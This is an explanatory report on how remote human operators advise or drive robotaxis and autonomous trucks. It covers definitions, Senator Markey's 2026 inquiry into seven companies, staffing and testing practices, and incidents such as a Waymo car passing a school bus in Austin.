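# Rules for the Remote Human Operators of Autonomous Vehicles and Robots

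## What remote operators do and why their work affects safety

Remote operators watch, advise or steer an autonomous machine from somewhere else. Companies that run robotaxis, driverless trucks, drones, ships and delivery robots employ them, directly or through outside vendors, because these machines sometimes encounter situations their designers did not prepare them for. *Fleet response* (2024), by the American robotaxi company Waymo, describes a typical exchange. A car comes to a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. Its automated driving system (the hardware and software that drive it) detects that a lane is shifting or closing but cannot confirm which one. It sends a question to a person in an operations centre, who looks at live video from the car's cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, rewinds the video if necessary, and answers. The system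 combines the answer with its other data and may take the open lane, or stop anyway if stopping looks safer. According to Waymo, the system resolves the vast majority of these situations without help.

The harm a remote operator's wrong answer could do depends on how much it influences what the vehicle or robot does. Engineers, companies and legislators disagree about how much influence operators' answers have, and even about what to call the operators' jobs.

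### Monitoring, assisting and driving

Most American definitions come from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), an engineering taxonomy of automated driving. Its central concept is the "dynamic driving task", which is everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, controlling speed, detecting, classifying and responding to objects, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. The task does not include choosing a destination or departure time.

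A remote driver performs part or all of that task in real time, and can overrule the automated system on steering and speed. A remote assistant gives information or advice when the system encounters a situation it cannot manage, but the system keeps performing the whole driving task. The taxonomy gives two examples of assistance. In one, a person supplies a new path around unannounced roadworks. In the other, a car stops for a large object in its lane, and a person looks through the cameras, sees that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed.

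J3016 treats monitoring as something people and machines do, not as a separate job, but distinguishes it from being reachable. Someone who hears a telephone ring was not necessarily monitoring it. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, turns a similar distinction into a test in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*. He calls the job supervision if the person has to notice the trouble, and calls the person a "decider" if the automation has to detect the trouble and request help. BSI (2023), the British national standards body, is stricter. It groups monitoring, assistance and driving together as remote operations, and classes anyone who monitors the road in order to make immediate safety-critical interventions as a remote driver, even if that person never touches a control.

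Two bills in the U.S. Congress would set rules for automated commercial vehicles such as trucks and buses. Both borrow SAE's terms but describe remote assistance differently from SAE. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AMERICA DRIVES Act* (2025) copies the definition of a remote driver word for word but softens the definition of assistance. It replaces SAE's condition, that the system meets a situation it "cannot manage", with situations where assistance "could provide clarity", which makes the help sound optional. The BUILD America 250 Act is a five-year funding package for roads, transit and rail, with one part on automated commercial vehicles. A House committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 in May 2026. According to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026), the bill's rules cover "remote assistants performing covered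 aspects of the dynamic driving task". Under J3016, a person who performs any of the driving task is a driver, so nobody fits that description, though the drafters evidently thought some people do.

### What a mistaken, absent or malicious person could cause

If a remote assistant does not respond, the companies rely on the vehicle to reach a minimal risk condition. J3016 defines this as a stable, stopped condition that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may stop on the hard shoulder, but stopping in the travel lane also meets the definition. Robotaxis are SAE Level 4 vehicles, so their driving systems must be able to reach this condition without human help. Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), a driverless-truck company, told him that a truck whose request goes unanswered would carry out a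 safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

For one vehicle, then, the absence of a remote assistant should cause little more than a delay. The risk is greater when many vehicles are affected at once. *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2025) warns that a power cut or an earthquake could leave dozens or hundreds of robotaxis blocking roads that emergency crews need. After Waymo cars had trouble during one power cut, a commentator at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society speculated that the cars had either lost contact with their assistants or stayed in contact but rejected every suggestion. The second possibility is awkward for the companies because a car that can reject an assistant's mistakes can also reject sound advice.

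A remote operator's mistake can cause a car to drive unsafely. In January 2024, a Waymo car entered a junction against a red light after a remote operator gave it a wrong command, and a moped rider fell, apparently while reacting to the car. Two years later, another Waymo car drove past a school bus after a remote operator wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

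A malicious assistant could deliberately give vehicles wrong answers, or strand them by not answering. Assistants have less control over a vehicle than a driver does, but each one serves a whole pool of vehicles. MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026) quotes Markey's letter to the companies, which raised the possibility that hostile actors could seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". Aurora replied that its trucks accept no remote steering, braking or acceleration from anyone, including its own staff.

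Remote drivers have the most direct control over a vehicle. If one misjudges a gap, or sees it late because the connection is slow, the vehicle can hit something, as it could with a careless driver on board. A hostile remote driver could crash it deliberately. If the vehicle loses its remote driver in the middle of a manoeuvre, it has to avoid a crash on its own. Tesla, which allows remote driving as a last resort, told Markey that it caps the speed at 10 miles per hour.

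A monitor does harm mainly by failing to act, whether by dozing, watching the wrong screen, or deliberately ignoring a warning. Even an honest and attentive monitor may react too slowly. Koopman considers the often-quoted ten seconds for taking over plausible on an empty highway. But when something is already going wrong in front of the car, he expects a person to need perhaps 45 seconds or a minute to understand the scene, and the crash may have happened by then.

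### The dispute over advice and driving

Nearly all the companies say their assistants never drive. Tesla is an exception, since it allows remote driving as a last resort. Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its assistants respond to specific requests and that the automated system can use or reject what they offer. Both Waymo and Aurora cite an industry guideline that separates assistance from driving, SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case*. The guideline gives their position only limited support, because a consortium of the companies wrote it and Aurora says it led the work on the definitions.

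J3016 gives them better support. Its definition of a remote driver excludes anyone who merely creates conditions that the system senses or receives, such as a police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign. Andrew Miller argues similarly in the newsletter Changing Lanes that the remote person is a trusted source of information, and that the system remains responsible for how it uses that information.

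Koopman's objection also draws on J3016, which lists recognising and classifying objects among the parts of the driving task and defines a driver as someone who performs "part or all" of that task in real time. The person who identified the empty bag seems to meet that definition. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman accepts that Waymo's assistants do not steer the cars. But in response to a Waymo witness who told the Senate that the human's answer is "just one additional input", Koopman points out that the accelerator pedal in a modern car is also one computer input among many.

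In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman imagines a shuttle on a fixed track, whose driver decides only whether to stop or go at traffic lights. He then changes the job one step at a time. The driver moves to a remote centre with a video feed and pedals, and is still a driver. Two buttons, "stop" and "go", replace the pedals. Software begins to handle most of the lights while the person watches and corrects it. When the software is unsure, it now stops and asks, "Is this light green or red?" Once it has become reliable, the person is connected only for those questions. The "go" button then turns out to feed a machine-learning system that practically always moves off when it receives the signal. Finally, the person is renamed a "remote assistant" and nothing else changes. Koopman can find no step, other than the change of title, at which the person stopped being a driver.

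Koopman's argument is most open to challenge at the machine-learning step, where he stipulates that pressing the button all but guarantees movement. The person would have much less power if the system checked for crossing traffic and refused to go. How much power the person has therefore depends on how often real systems refuse bad advice, and the public has very little information about that. Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey that it validates this behaviour with every software release, but gave no figure. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office, says all seven companies withheld even the frequency of remote interventions. The red-light and school-bus incidents show that the check can fail, but not how often.

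Koopman also argues that if a different answer would have changed what the vehicle did, the person answering had a part in the result, and if it would have changed nothing, asking was a waste of time. This argument is hard to rebut when the car waits for a reply, but it is weaker for the many requests that the system settles before anyone responds.

Licensing and working hours both depend on how a bill classifies remote workers. Under the BUILD America 250 Act, as Peters and colleagues summarise it, people in the covered remote roles would need the qualifications and licence for commercial vehicles, and any time they spent monitoring would count as driving time under the federal limits on drivers' hours. They would also have to work in the United States. The AMERICA DRIVES Act would have the Transportation Secretary clarify that rules on hours, drug testing and commercial licences do not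 apply to an automated system, or to a vehicle that drives itself with no human driver on board. Because that bill does not treat assistants as drivers, none of those rules would apparently apply to them.

What remote operators do also affects liability. Yoshida's *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question* explains that if a statute names the remote person as the driver, traffic offences, drink-driving law and accident-reporting duties may apply to that person, and the employer can be liable for the employee's carelessness. Koopman argues that where no human counts as negligent, victims must bring a product liability case, which costs more and which they are more likely to lose. He disclaims legal expertise, and a court might well find a remote assistant careless without calling them a driver. His own list of roles is consistent with this, since he would have a decider owe due care for each answer,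 whatever their job title. In an essay whose abstract Solum (2026) posted as *Wansley on Backroom Drivers*, law professor Matthew Wansley similarly treats the role of remote staff as safety-critical, whether they advise or steer.

### The person as a safety-critical component

Engineers have a standard way of handling anything safety-critical. For a brake sensor, they specify what it must measure, how accurately and how fast. The manufacturer tests the sensor before fitting it, and the vehicle monitors it in use. The design assumes that the sensor will eventually fail, so a spare takes over or the vehicle stops. Companies already manage remote assistants in much this way. Waymo's reply to Markey describes a separate certification test for each type of request and instant decertification for mistakes. Aurora requires a truck to stay safe when nobody replies, as an engineer would require it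 to stay safe when a sensor stops working. This approach is useful because it focuses on whether the whole system stays safe after one bad answer, which matters more to other road users than who gave the answer.

The analogy fails in several ways. People tire, and their performance tends to drop at the same time, because a storm that confuses a hundred cars sends a hundred requests to the same few rooms. People can also take bribes. A bribed assistant can pass every test and work well for months, then give one false answer at a moment somebody else has chosen, and an average error rate would not reveal that risk. Workers also have rights to rest, privacy and fair treatment, which limit how closely an employer may watch them and how abruptly it may replace them. An employer may also make allowances for people that it would not make for a sensor. According to the Office of Senator Edward J.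 Markey, Motional, one of the seven companies, employs a few assistants who cannot obtain a driving licence because of a physical disability. Koopman adds that it is unjust to blame an operator for a mistake that the system's design made inevitable.

The remote assistant's job can also only be partly specified. Companies give it to people because nobody could list the situations in advance, and software could do the job if an engineer could write down exactly what the assistant should do.

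### Four controls

Rules for remote operators mostly combine four controls, each of which answers a different failure.

| Control | What it establishes | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The person at the screen is the person the company hired | An impostor |
| Credential | That person can do this particular job | An incompetent operator |
| Location | That person works where the relevant authorities can inspect, question and prosecute | An operator beyond legal reach |
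| Workstation | The computer is a known machine in an approved state, on secure premises | Compromised equipment |

Verifying a remote operator's identity takes two checks. Identity proofing, usually done at hiring, establishes that operators are who they claim to be. Authentication then checks at each login that the user is that same person. A company that does only identity proofing cannot tell when an operator has let someone else use the account.

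A driving licence is evidence that a remote operator knows the rules of the road, but interpreting an ambiguous scene through a camera is a different skill. A test on that task is better evidence that the operator can do it.

The argument for rules on where remote operators work is largely about jurisdiction. Markey's office warns that overseas centres may be subject to foreign law instead of American cybersecurity and data-protection requirements. Koopman doubts that blaming remote assistants who live outside the jurisdiction where a crash happened would do much for road safety.

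Workstation security controls matter even when the operator is honest and skilled, because malicious software could show the operator false information or change an answer after the operator submits it. One defence is device attestation, in which a computer provides cryptographic evidence that it is a known machine in an approved state. Attestation also makes a stolen password much less useful on an unapproved computer.

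None of the four checks can replace another. An impostor may be very good at the job, and a licensed employee in the right country may be using an infected machine. An exhausted or bribed employee can still be the right person, qualified, within reach of the law and at an approved computer, and so pass all four checks. A location rule at least makes prosecution possible afterwards. Stopping a false answer before the vehicle moves requires a check on the answer itself, either by a second person or by an automated system that can refuse it.

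## Seven American companies and the standards they set for themselves

The United States has no federal standard for how companies check, train or supervise remote assistants, and only a few states have rules of their own. The companies have therefore set most of the standards themselves, and before 2026 they published little about them. Most of what the public knows comes from an inquiry by Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, in February and March of that year.

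### Senator Markey's inquiry

On February 3, Markey wrote to Aurora, Waymo, Tesla and four other companies: Motional and Amazon's Zoox, which work on robotaxis; May Mobility, which provides driverless rides with transit authorities and ride-hailing firms; and Nuro, which develops a driving system for other manufacturers' vehicles. The letter contains 14 questions (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Eleven cover the remote assistants' role, how often they intervene, where they work, their licences and sobriety, and the security of the connection. In the other three, Markey asks for details of any crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part, an account of training and supervision, and copies of internal policies.

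Markey compared remote assistants to aircraft dispatchers, a regulated profession whose members plan flights from the ground jointly with the captain. He complained that no federal or state law explicitly required remote operators to be sober on duty. In Waymo's reply, its head of operations, a former naval aviator, rejected the comparison to dispatchers because a dispatcher follows a flight from start to finish, while an assistant answers one question and returns to a pool. The assistant therefore has less responsibility for any one trip, but also knows less about what was happening before the question arrived.

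The day after Markey sent the letters, executives from Tesla and Waymo appeared at the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing on self-driving cars, *Hit the Road, Mac* (2026). Under Markey's questioning, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, disclosed that some of the company's remote assistants work in the Philippines. SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026) quotes Peña's defence that "they do not remotely drive the vehicles" and Markey's view that foreign influence over American vehicles "is a safety issue".

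Waymo and Aurora replied on February 17, the deadline. The same day, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Representative Carter separately asked the Transportation Department to investigate Waymo's Philippine staff. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox replied on March 3 and Tesla on March 26, while Markey's staff pressed several of them for more details.

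Markey published his report on March 31. In a press release, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) promised a bill that would set standards for remote assistants' location, latency and qualifications, and impose reporting duties on the companies. Markey also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to open an investigation. That request was milder than the press release. In the request, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) granted that remote assistants are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup.

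### What the companies reported

The two tables below summarise the seven replies. "Unanswered" marks a point that Markey asked about but the company did not address. He did not ask directly who employed the assistants, so a gap in that column is not evidence that the company was evasive.

| Company | Role allowed | Site | Employer | Driving licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advice only | Coppell, Texas; Pittsburgh | Aurora | U.S. licence |
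| May Mobility | Suggests or approves driving choices | Ann Arbor, Michigan | May Mobility | U.S. licence |
| Motional | Suggests or approves paths; may direct a car to move or stop | Las Vegas | Motional, by implication | Unanswered in the letter; later, U.S. licence with a few exceptions for disability |
| Nuro | Limited advice | United States; cities unanswered | Nuro | U.S. licence |
| Tesla | Advice, path changes and commands; direct driving up to 10 mph | Austin; Palo Alto | Tesla | U.S. licence, held for at least three years |
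| Waymo | Advice; U.S. event team can prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph | Arizona; Michigan; two Philippine cities | Vendors in the Philippines; not stated for the U.S. | Required; Philippine licence for staff there |
| Zoox | Monitoring and advice | United States; cities unanswered | Zoox, by implication | Valid licence; country not stated |

| Company | Background check | Drug and alcohol testing | Login method | Workplace rules |
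|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Driving record, with five years' history | At hiring; on suspicion | Unanswered | Limits on personal devices and irrelevant talk |
| May Mobility | Criminal, driving and sex-offender records | No tests mentioned; questionnaire and manager's check before each shift | Multi-factor | Phones out of reach; no general web browsing |
| Motional | Yes; contents unanswered | On signs of impairment | "Modern authentication"; method unanswered | Supervisors on site; device rules unanswered |
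| Nuro | Driving record | Regular, modelled on federal transport rules | "Strong authentication"; method unanswered | Unanswered, beyond a fatigue programme |
| Tesla | Criminal and driving records | At hiring; random; on suspicion; after accidents | Hardware-based multi-factor | Software detects inattention; device rules unanswered |
| Waymo | Criminal and driving records, five years clean | At hiring; 45% at random each quarter; on suspicion | Hardware-backed multi-factor, on company devices | No personal devices on the floor; badge entry |
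| Zoox | General check and driving record | At hiring; later tests not mentioned | Multi-factor | Sensitive data may not leave the centre |

Two of the report's five findings follow directly from the companies' answers. Waymo is the only one of the seven with assistants abroad, and the only one where a substantial share of its assistants have no U.S. licence. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey calls the overseas staffing a "risky practice", a judgement that Waymo disputes.

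Six of the seven companies claimed that their driving systems would ignore dangerous advice. The report attributes this claim to all seven, but Tesla did not make it. Tesla's letter describes checks on the connection and the car's condition before the car accepts a command, and limits on speed and acceleration, but gives no assurance that the car would refuse an unsafe instruction. The omission matters more at Tesla than it would elsewhere because Tesla's remote operators can drive the car.

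All seven companies require a driving licence in some form, though Motional makes individual exceptions. Markey's original letter had also warned that many remote operators need no licence, which may be true of the law in many states. Regulators set some of the rules the companies follow. Zoox has to meet California's training requirements and the conditions of a federal exemption for its vehicles, and Nuro reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles reviews its assistants in that state before adding them to the company's permits.

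### Waymo's assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines

Waymo gave one of the fullest replies. About half of its assistants work in two Philippine cities, where outside vendors oversee them alongside Waymo's own supervisors. The rest work in Arizona and Michigan. If one centre fails, the system sends its work to another.

Waymo said that about 70 remote operators were on duty worldwide at any given time. It did not give the total workforce, but filling 70 positions around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week (70 × 168). That would require roughly 300 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

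Waymo had just over 3,000 vehicles and 70 assistants on duty, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. The ratio on the road was probably different. Some vehicles would have been parked or charging, which lowers the ratio, and some of the 70 assistants were specialists who spent their time on collisions and towing, which raises it. The figure is also out of date, because Waymo expanded from six American cities in February to 15 by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

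An average of 43 is also a poor guide to what happens when requests surge. On December 20, 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to the state's utilities commission that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send an assistant a request to confirm that they may go, and wait for the answer. At about 5 p.m., requests began to rise far above their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars were left standing at junctions. Waymo suspended the service within an hour.

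In the affected area, 829 Waymo cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that day, some of them because of ordinary congestion. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The filing suggests that the cars sent more requests for help than the available staff could handle, whereas commentators had wondered whether the cars had lost their connection or were rejecting advice. The cars waited in the way of other traffic, which qualifies the companies' assurance that a car copes safely when nobody answers. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a blacked-out area so that cars there request help less often.

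Waymo said in its reply to Markey that its Philippine assistants must hold a driving licence that the Philippine Land Transportation Office recognises, have a clean driving record, pass drug tests and speak English at B2, the upper-intermediate level on the European scale. Waymo says it "continuously" verifies the licences, but does not say whether it uses a live link to government records or frequent manual checks. Applicants in every location also take tests of colour vision and spatial recognition, which directly affect how well someone can read a road scene on a screen.

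Waymo sends complex events to a separate Event Response Team, which is based entirely in the United States and made up of its most experienced assistants. They respond to collisions, talk to police and passengers, collect data for regulators and arrange towing. If a car has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained member can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo says nobody has ever used this tool outside training.

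Below that team, Waymo divides the work by type of request. The simplest requests are to check whether a car is clean or still occupied, and the harder ones are to find a path around an obstacle. Trainees attend lectures, watch experienced assistants, practise on recordings of real events, work on live requests under supervision and then take separate certification tests. The software gives assistants access only to the tools they have qualified to use, and they cannot change those permissions. Anyone who loses a certification over a mistake has to retrain before returning to live requests, and everyone has to recertify every six months.

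Waymo did not disclose how many people fail the tests or how often qualified assistants answer wrongly. It measures assistants on correctness and handling time, and they could make more mistakes if they feel pressure to answer quickly.

### An audit against the industry's own guideline

Waymo is also the only one of the seven to report an independent audit of its remote assistance. TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, spent several months reviewing that programme and Waymo's safety case, the structured argument that its cars are safe enough. The remote assistance audit included a several-day visit to watch operations. Waymo (2025) announced that its policies and practices conformed to the industry's best practice on remote assistance. In its later reply to Markey, Waymo added that the auditors looked at cybersecurity and at whether the work counted as assistance rather than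 remote driving.

The best practice, published by an industry group called the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), is the guideline that Waymo and Aurora cite when they distinguish remote assistance from driving. According to Aurora, it also gives guidance on training assistants and responding to the events that trigger a request. In his letter, Markey criticised the document for failing to identify the safety risks that remote assistance could introduce.

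An audit of this kind can establish that a company follows the guideline. The audit gave outsiders more reason to trust Waymo's description of its training, because auditors had checked it. But the result can be only as demanding as the guideline, and Waymo's announcement contains no error rates or list of shortcomings. Waymo also does not identify the centre that the auditors visited, an important omission for readers worried about vendor staff in the Philippines.

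### Keeping assistants alert and sober

The companies differ widely on working hours. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, three or four days in a row. May Mobility's shift lasts seven hours and 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Tesla typically allows seven and a half hours of active work and no more than five days in a row, while Waymo's typical shifts span nine hours. The jobs differ, and an assistant who rarely receives a request may tire differently from one who receives them constantly, but none of the companies cites evidence for the hours it chose.

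Waymo gives the most precise figure on drug testing. Every three months, 45% of its assistants take a random drug and alcohol test, so each assistant has a 55% chance of not being tested that quarter. If each quarter's draw is independent, the chance of not being tested all year is 0.55⁴, or about 9%. In a workforce of 300, about 27 people would go the whole year without a random test. Waymo could test everybody within three quarters by excluding people it had already tested, but staff would then know that they were safe for a while after each test. Independent draws keep the tests unpredictable, though they miss some people. Tesla also tests at random but doesn't give a rate, so the same calculation isn't possible for its staff.

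Random tests may deter drug use over a year, but they are poor evidence that a particular assistant is sober on a given shift, because alcohol leaves the body within hours. May Mobility addresses this more directly by checking its assistants before each shift. They answer a questionnaire about whether they are rested and sober, and a manager assesses whether they are fit to work. A drunk assistant could still lie on the questionnaire, and the manager might not notice.

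### Tesla's remote driving

Tesla gives its remote operators much more power over the car. They can change its path, nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards, unlock its doors and reboot its systems. They can also drive it remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. Before they start driving, the car must be moving at 2 mph or less according to one part of Tesla's letter, and stationary according to another. Tesla says it allows remote driving so that it can move a badly placed car without waiting for emergency services or its own recovery staff.

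Waymo's nearest equivalent is the event team's tool, which is limited to 2 mph. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a car at the 10 mph limit has 25 times as much as the same car at 2 mph.

Tesla did not answer Markey's question about crashes involving remote operators, although at least two had already happened. In July 2025, a remote operator in Austin drove a car over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Tesla had asked NHTSA to keep its accounts of crashes confidential, and they became public only in May, after Markey had published his report. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* adds that both cars had a safety monitor behind the wheel. The monitors could presumably have moved the cars themselves, which makes these cases hard to reconcile with remote driving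 as a last resort for cars that nobody can reach.

A third crash happened in Houston in May 2026. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reports that an operator helping a car out of a dead-end road hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph, causing minor damage. All three crashes happened below the speed cap Tesla described to Markey. The low speeds probably limited the harm, but the operators still could not see well enough to avoid the obstacles. Electrek points out that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. This proves little, because crash reports omit successful interventions and Tesla does not publish their number.

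### What a driving licence proves about this job

Markey's office treats a U.S. licence as the most basic qualification for a remote assistant, because getting one requires passing an exam on the rules of the road. It argues that a foreign licence is no substitute because those rules vary from place to place. U.S. states also issue their own licences and write their own traffic laws. A Waymo assistant in Michigan may be assisting a car in San Francisco, but no company reported requiring a licence from the state where the vehicle is driving.

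The argument is stronger against a Philippine licence than a Michigan one, because the differences are likely to be greater. An American driver, for example, has grown up around yellow school buses with folding stop signs. Waymo says it trains its overseas staff on local road rules, which could make up for the differences if done well.

Much of a driving test, such as parking, has no bearing on the work of a remote assistant who never touches a steering wheel. Motional evidently agrees, since it makes exceptions to its licence requirement for disability. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey accepted this as "markedly different" from Waymo's policy, and it does differ in scale and motive. But if the licence matters because of the exam on road rules, the office should want to know whether Motional's unlicensed assistants had passed an equivalent exam. The report does not address that.

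Requiring a licence also lets an employer check applicants' driving records. Aurora says it requires one for this reason, so that it can reject people with serious offences. A record of drunk driving is relevant to a safety-critical job even if the job involves no driving. For Waymo's Philippine staff, the value of this check depends on how completely local records capture offences, which Waymo does not discuss.

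A written exam on the rules where the vehicles operate would test the relevant knowledge better than a licence from either country, and Motional's disabled staff could take it too. Employers would still need to check each applicant's past conduct separately.

### How often people intervene

All seven companies withheld their intervention rates, which Waymo and May Mobility called confidential business information. May Mobility added that the numbers could mislead because companies count interventions differently, and Waymo argued that raw totals are not very informative because its cars resolve most requests before anyone answers. These objections have some merit, since a question about litter on the back seat should not count the same as one about a stopped school bus. But the companies could publish separate figures for each type of request and note how many the car resolved alone. Waymo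 already tracks requests by city, time of day and mileage to plan its staffing.

The available figures are partial and hard to interpret. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles caused about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% more recently. These percentages don't show whether the total number of interactions changed. If Motional had 100 interactions in some period of 2022, 90 involved such obstacles and ten had other causes. If other causes still produce ten interactions over the same length of time, the total has fallen to about 11. If the total is still 100, interactions with other causes have risen from ten to 94.

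Markey's letter cites an older discrepancy at Waymo. A former remote operator reportedly said in 2021 that he had to intervene about 30 times a day, while Waymo had reported only 21 "disengagements" in more than 600,000 miles of driving in 2020. The letter calls the reason for the discrepancy unclear. The two figures probably measure different things, because a disengagement means automated driving stops, while a car that receives advice keeps driving itself.

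Waymo's staffing figures are also consistent with very different rates of assistance. The company used 11,760 hours of assistance a week for about 400,000 trips, or 34 trips for every hour an assistant worked. If an answer takes 30 seconds, assistants who were busy half the time would give 60 answers an hour, or nearly two per trip. If they were busy a twentieth of the time, they would give six an hour, or about one for every six trips. Either is plausible for a service that needs spare capacity for surges.

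If one answer in 10,000 were dangerously wrong, the busier assistants would give about 70 dangerous answers a week and the less busy ones about seven. The vehicles might reject most of them, but the companies have not published the rejection rate either.

Koopman argued after the hearing that the question is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant together are acceptably safe. As evidence, Waymo reports that over 127 million miles its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers had in the same areas. Those figures should include any crashes its assistants helped cause, so the assistants' ordinary mistakes cannot have done enough harm to cancel the cars' advantage. The record is much weaker evidence about the risk from an impostor or a bribed assistant, who might do nothing wrong for years and then cause a crash on purpose.

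## Failures in which a remote operator played a part

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, the folding signs on the driver's side, were out. The morning was clear and the road was dry. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

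The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, has reconstructed what followed, partly from video. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its remote assistants the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed, this time on the Waymo car's side of the road. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same, and there was no crash.

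The NTSB's preliminary account, published in March 2026, does not explain why the assistant answered "No" or describe what was on the assistant's screen. The agency has not yet determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked whether the assistant held a U.S. driving licence, and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The assistant's location in Michigan makes both explanations less likely. Waymo mentions foreign licences only for its staff in the Philippines, and its one-way latency to American centres averages 150 milliseconds. The signals apparently stayed on throughout the exchange, so a delay that short can't explain the wrong answer, although a frozen picture could.

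There are other possible explanations. The assistant may have seen several cars pass the bus and assumed that its signals were off, or the passing cars may have briefly hidden the stop arms. The wording may also have contributed, because it combined two questions. "No" is correct both when the vehicle is not a school bus and when it is a school bus with its signals off, so the car could not tell which the assistant meant.

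Waymo's cars had also been passing school buses because of a software fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus and drove on while its signals were still on. Waymo updated the software in 3,067 vehicles, but the problem continued. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the update had worked. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the update.

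*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) counts 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, and reports Waymo's statement that it has received no school bus citation since March. The NTSB's preliminary account describes a remote assistant's answer only for January 12. The other violations may have been unrelated to remote assistance.

### Why the car accepted a wrong answer

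Zoox told Markey that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", and other companies gave similar assurances. A car can reject unsafe advice only when it has its own evidence about the point in question.

When a remote assistant suggests a path, the car usually has evidence to check it against. If the path runs through a parked lorry, the car's laser and radar sensors detect a solid object, and the car can reject the path. In Austin, the lane past the bus was presumably clear, so a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong. Driving on was illegal because of the bus's signals, and the car had requested help with those because its own sensor data was inconclusive.

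An example with invented numbers shows how much one answer can change. Suppose the car puts the chance that the signals are on at 50%, and its designers assume that assistants answer this question correctly 99% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on falls to 1%:

(0.5 × 0.01) ÷ (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.01

If the car had initially estimated a 95% chance that the signals were on, the same "No" would reduce that to about 16%. The more the designers trust the assistants' answers, the less the car's own estimate affects the result.

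Designers could still make the car cautious by requiring it to stay put until the chance that the signals are on is below one in a thousand. A single "No" would not be enough in either example, so the car would wait for the bus to retract its arms or for a second assistant to answer. If the car started at 50% and two assistants independently answered "No", the chance would fall to about one in 10,000. But the answers would not really be independent if both assistants saw the same poor picture. Second opinions also take up staff time, and a car that waits for one may block the road.

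### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's cars were waiting for confirmation of this kind when they blocked junctions in San Francisco during a power cut on December 20, 2025. They had coped well at first, and crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The Voice of San Francisco reports that Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the city's supervisors in March 2026 that the cars came to more dark junctions as the power cut lasted into the evening, and their requests gradually overloaded the assistants.

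A rough calculation shows how a service can gridlock when more cars need help at once. If all of the roughly 70 operators Waymo later reported having on duty were free to help, and each answer took 30 seconds, they could give 140 answers a minute. If 200 cars each needed an answer after every two minutes of driving, they would send 100 requests a minute, and the operators would keep up. With 829 cars, the number that made long stops in the affected area that day, each car would get an answer only about every six minutes, so it would drive for two minutes and then wait for about four.

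A legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noticed that some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. A remote assistant who answered the second car in a line could not help it until someone had answered the first. The scholar pointed out that this is hard to fix if the company treats each car's request separately.

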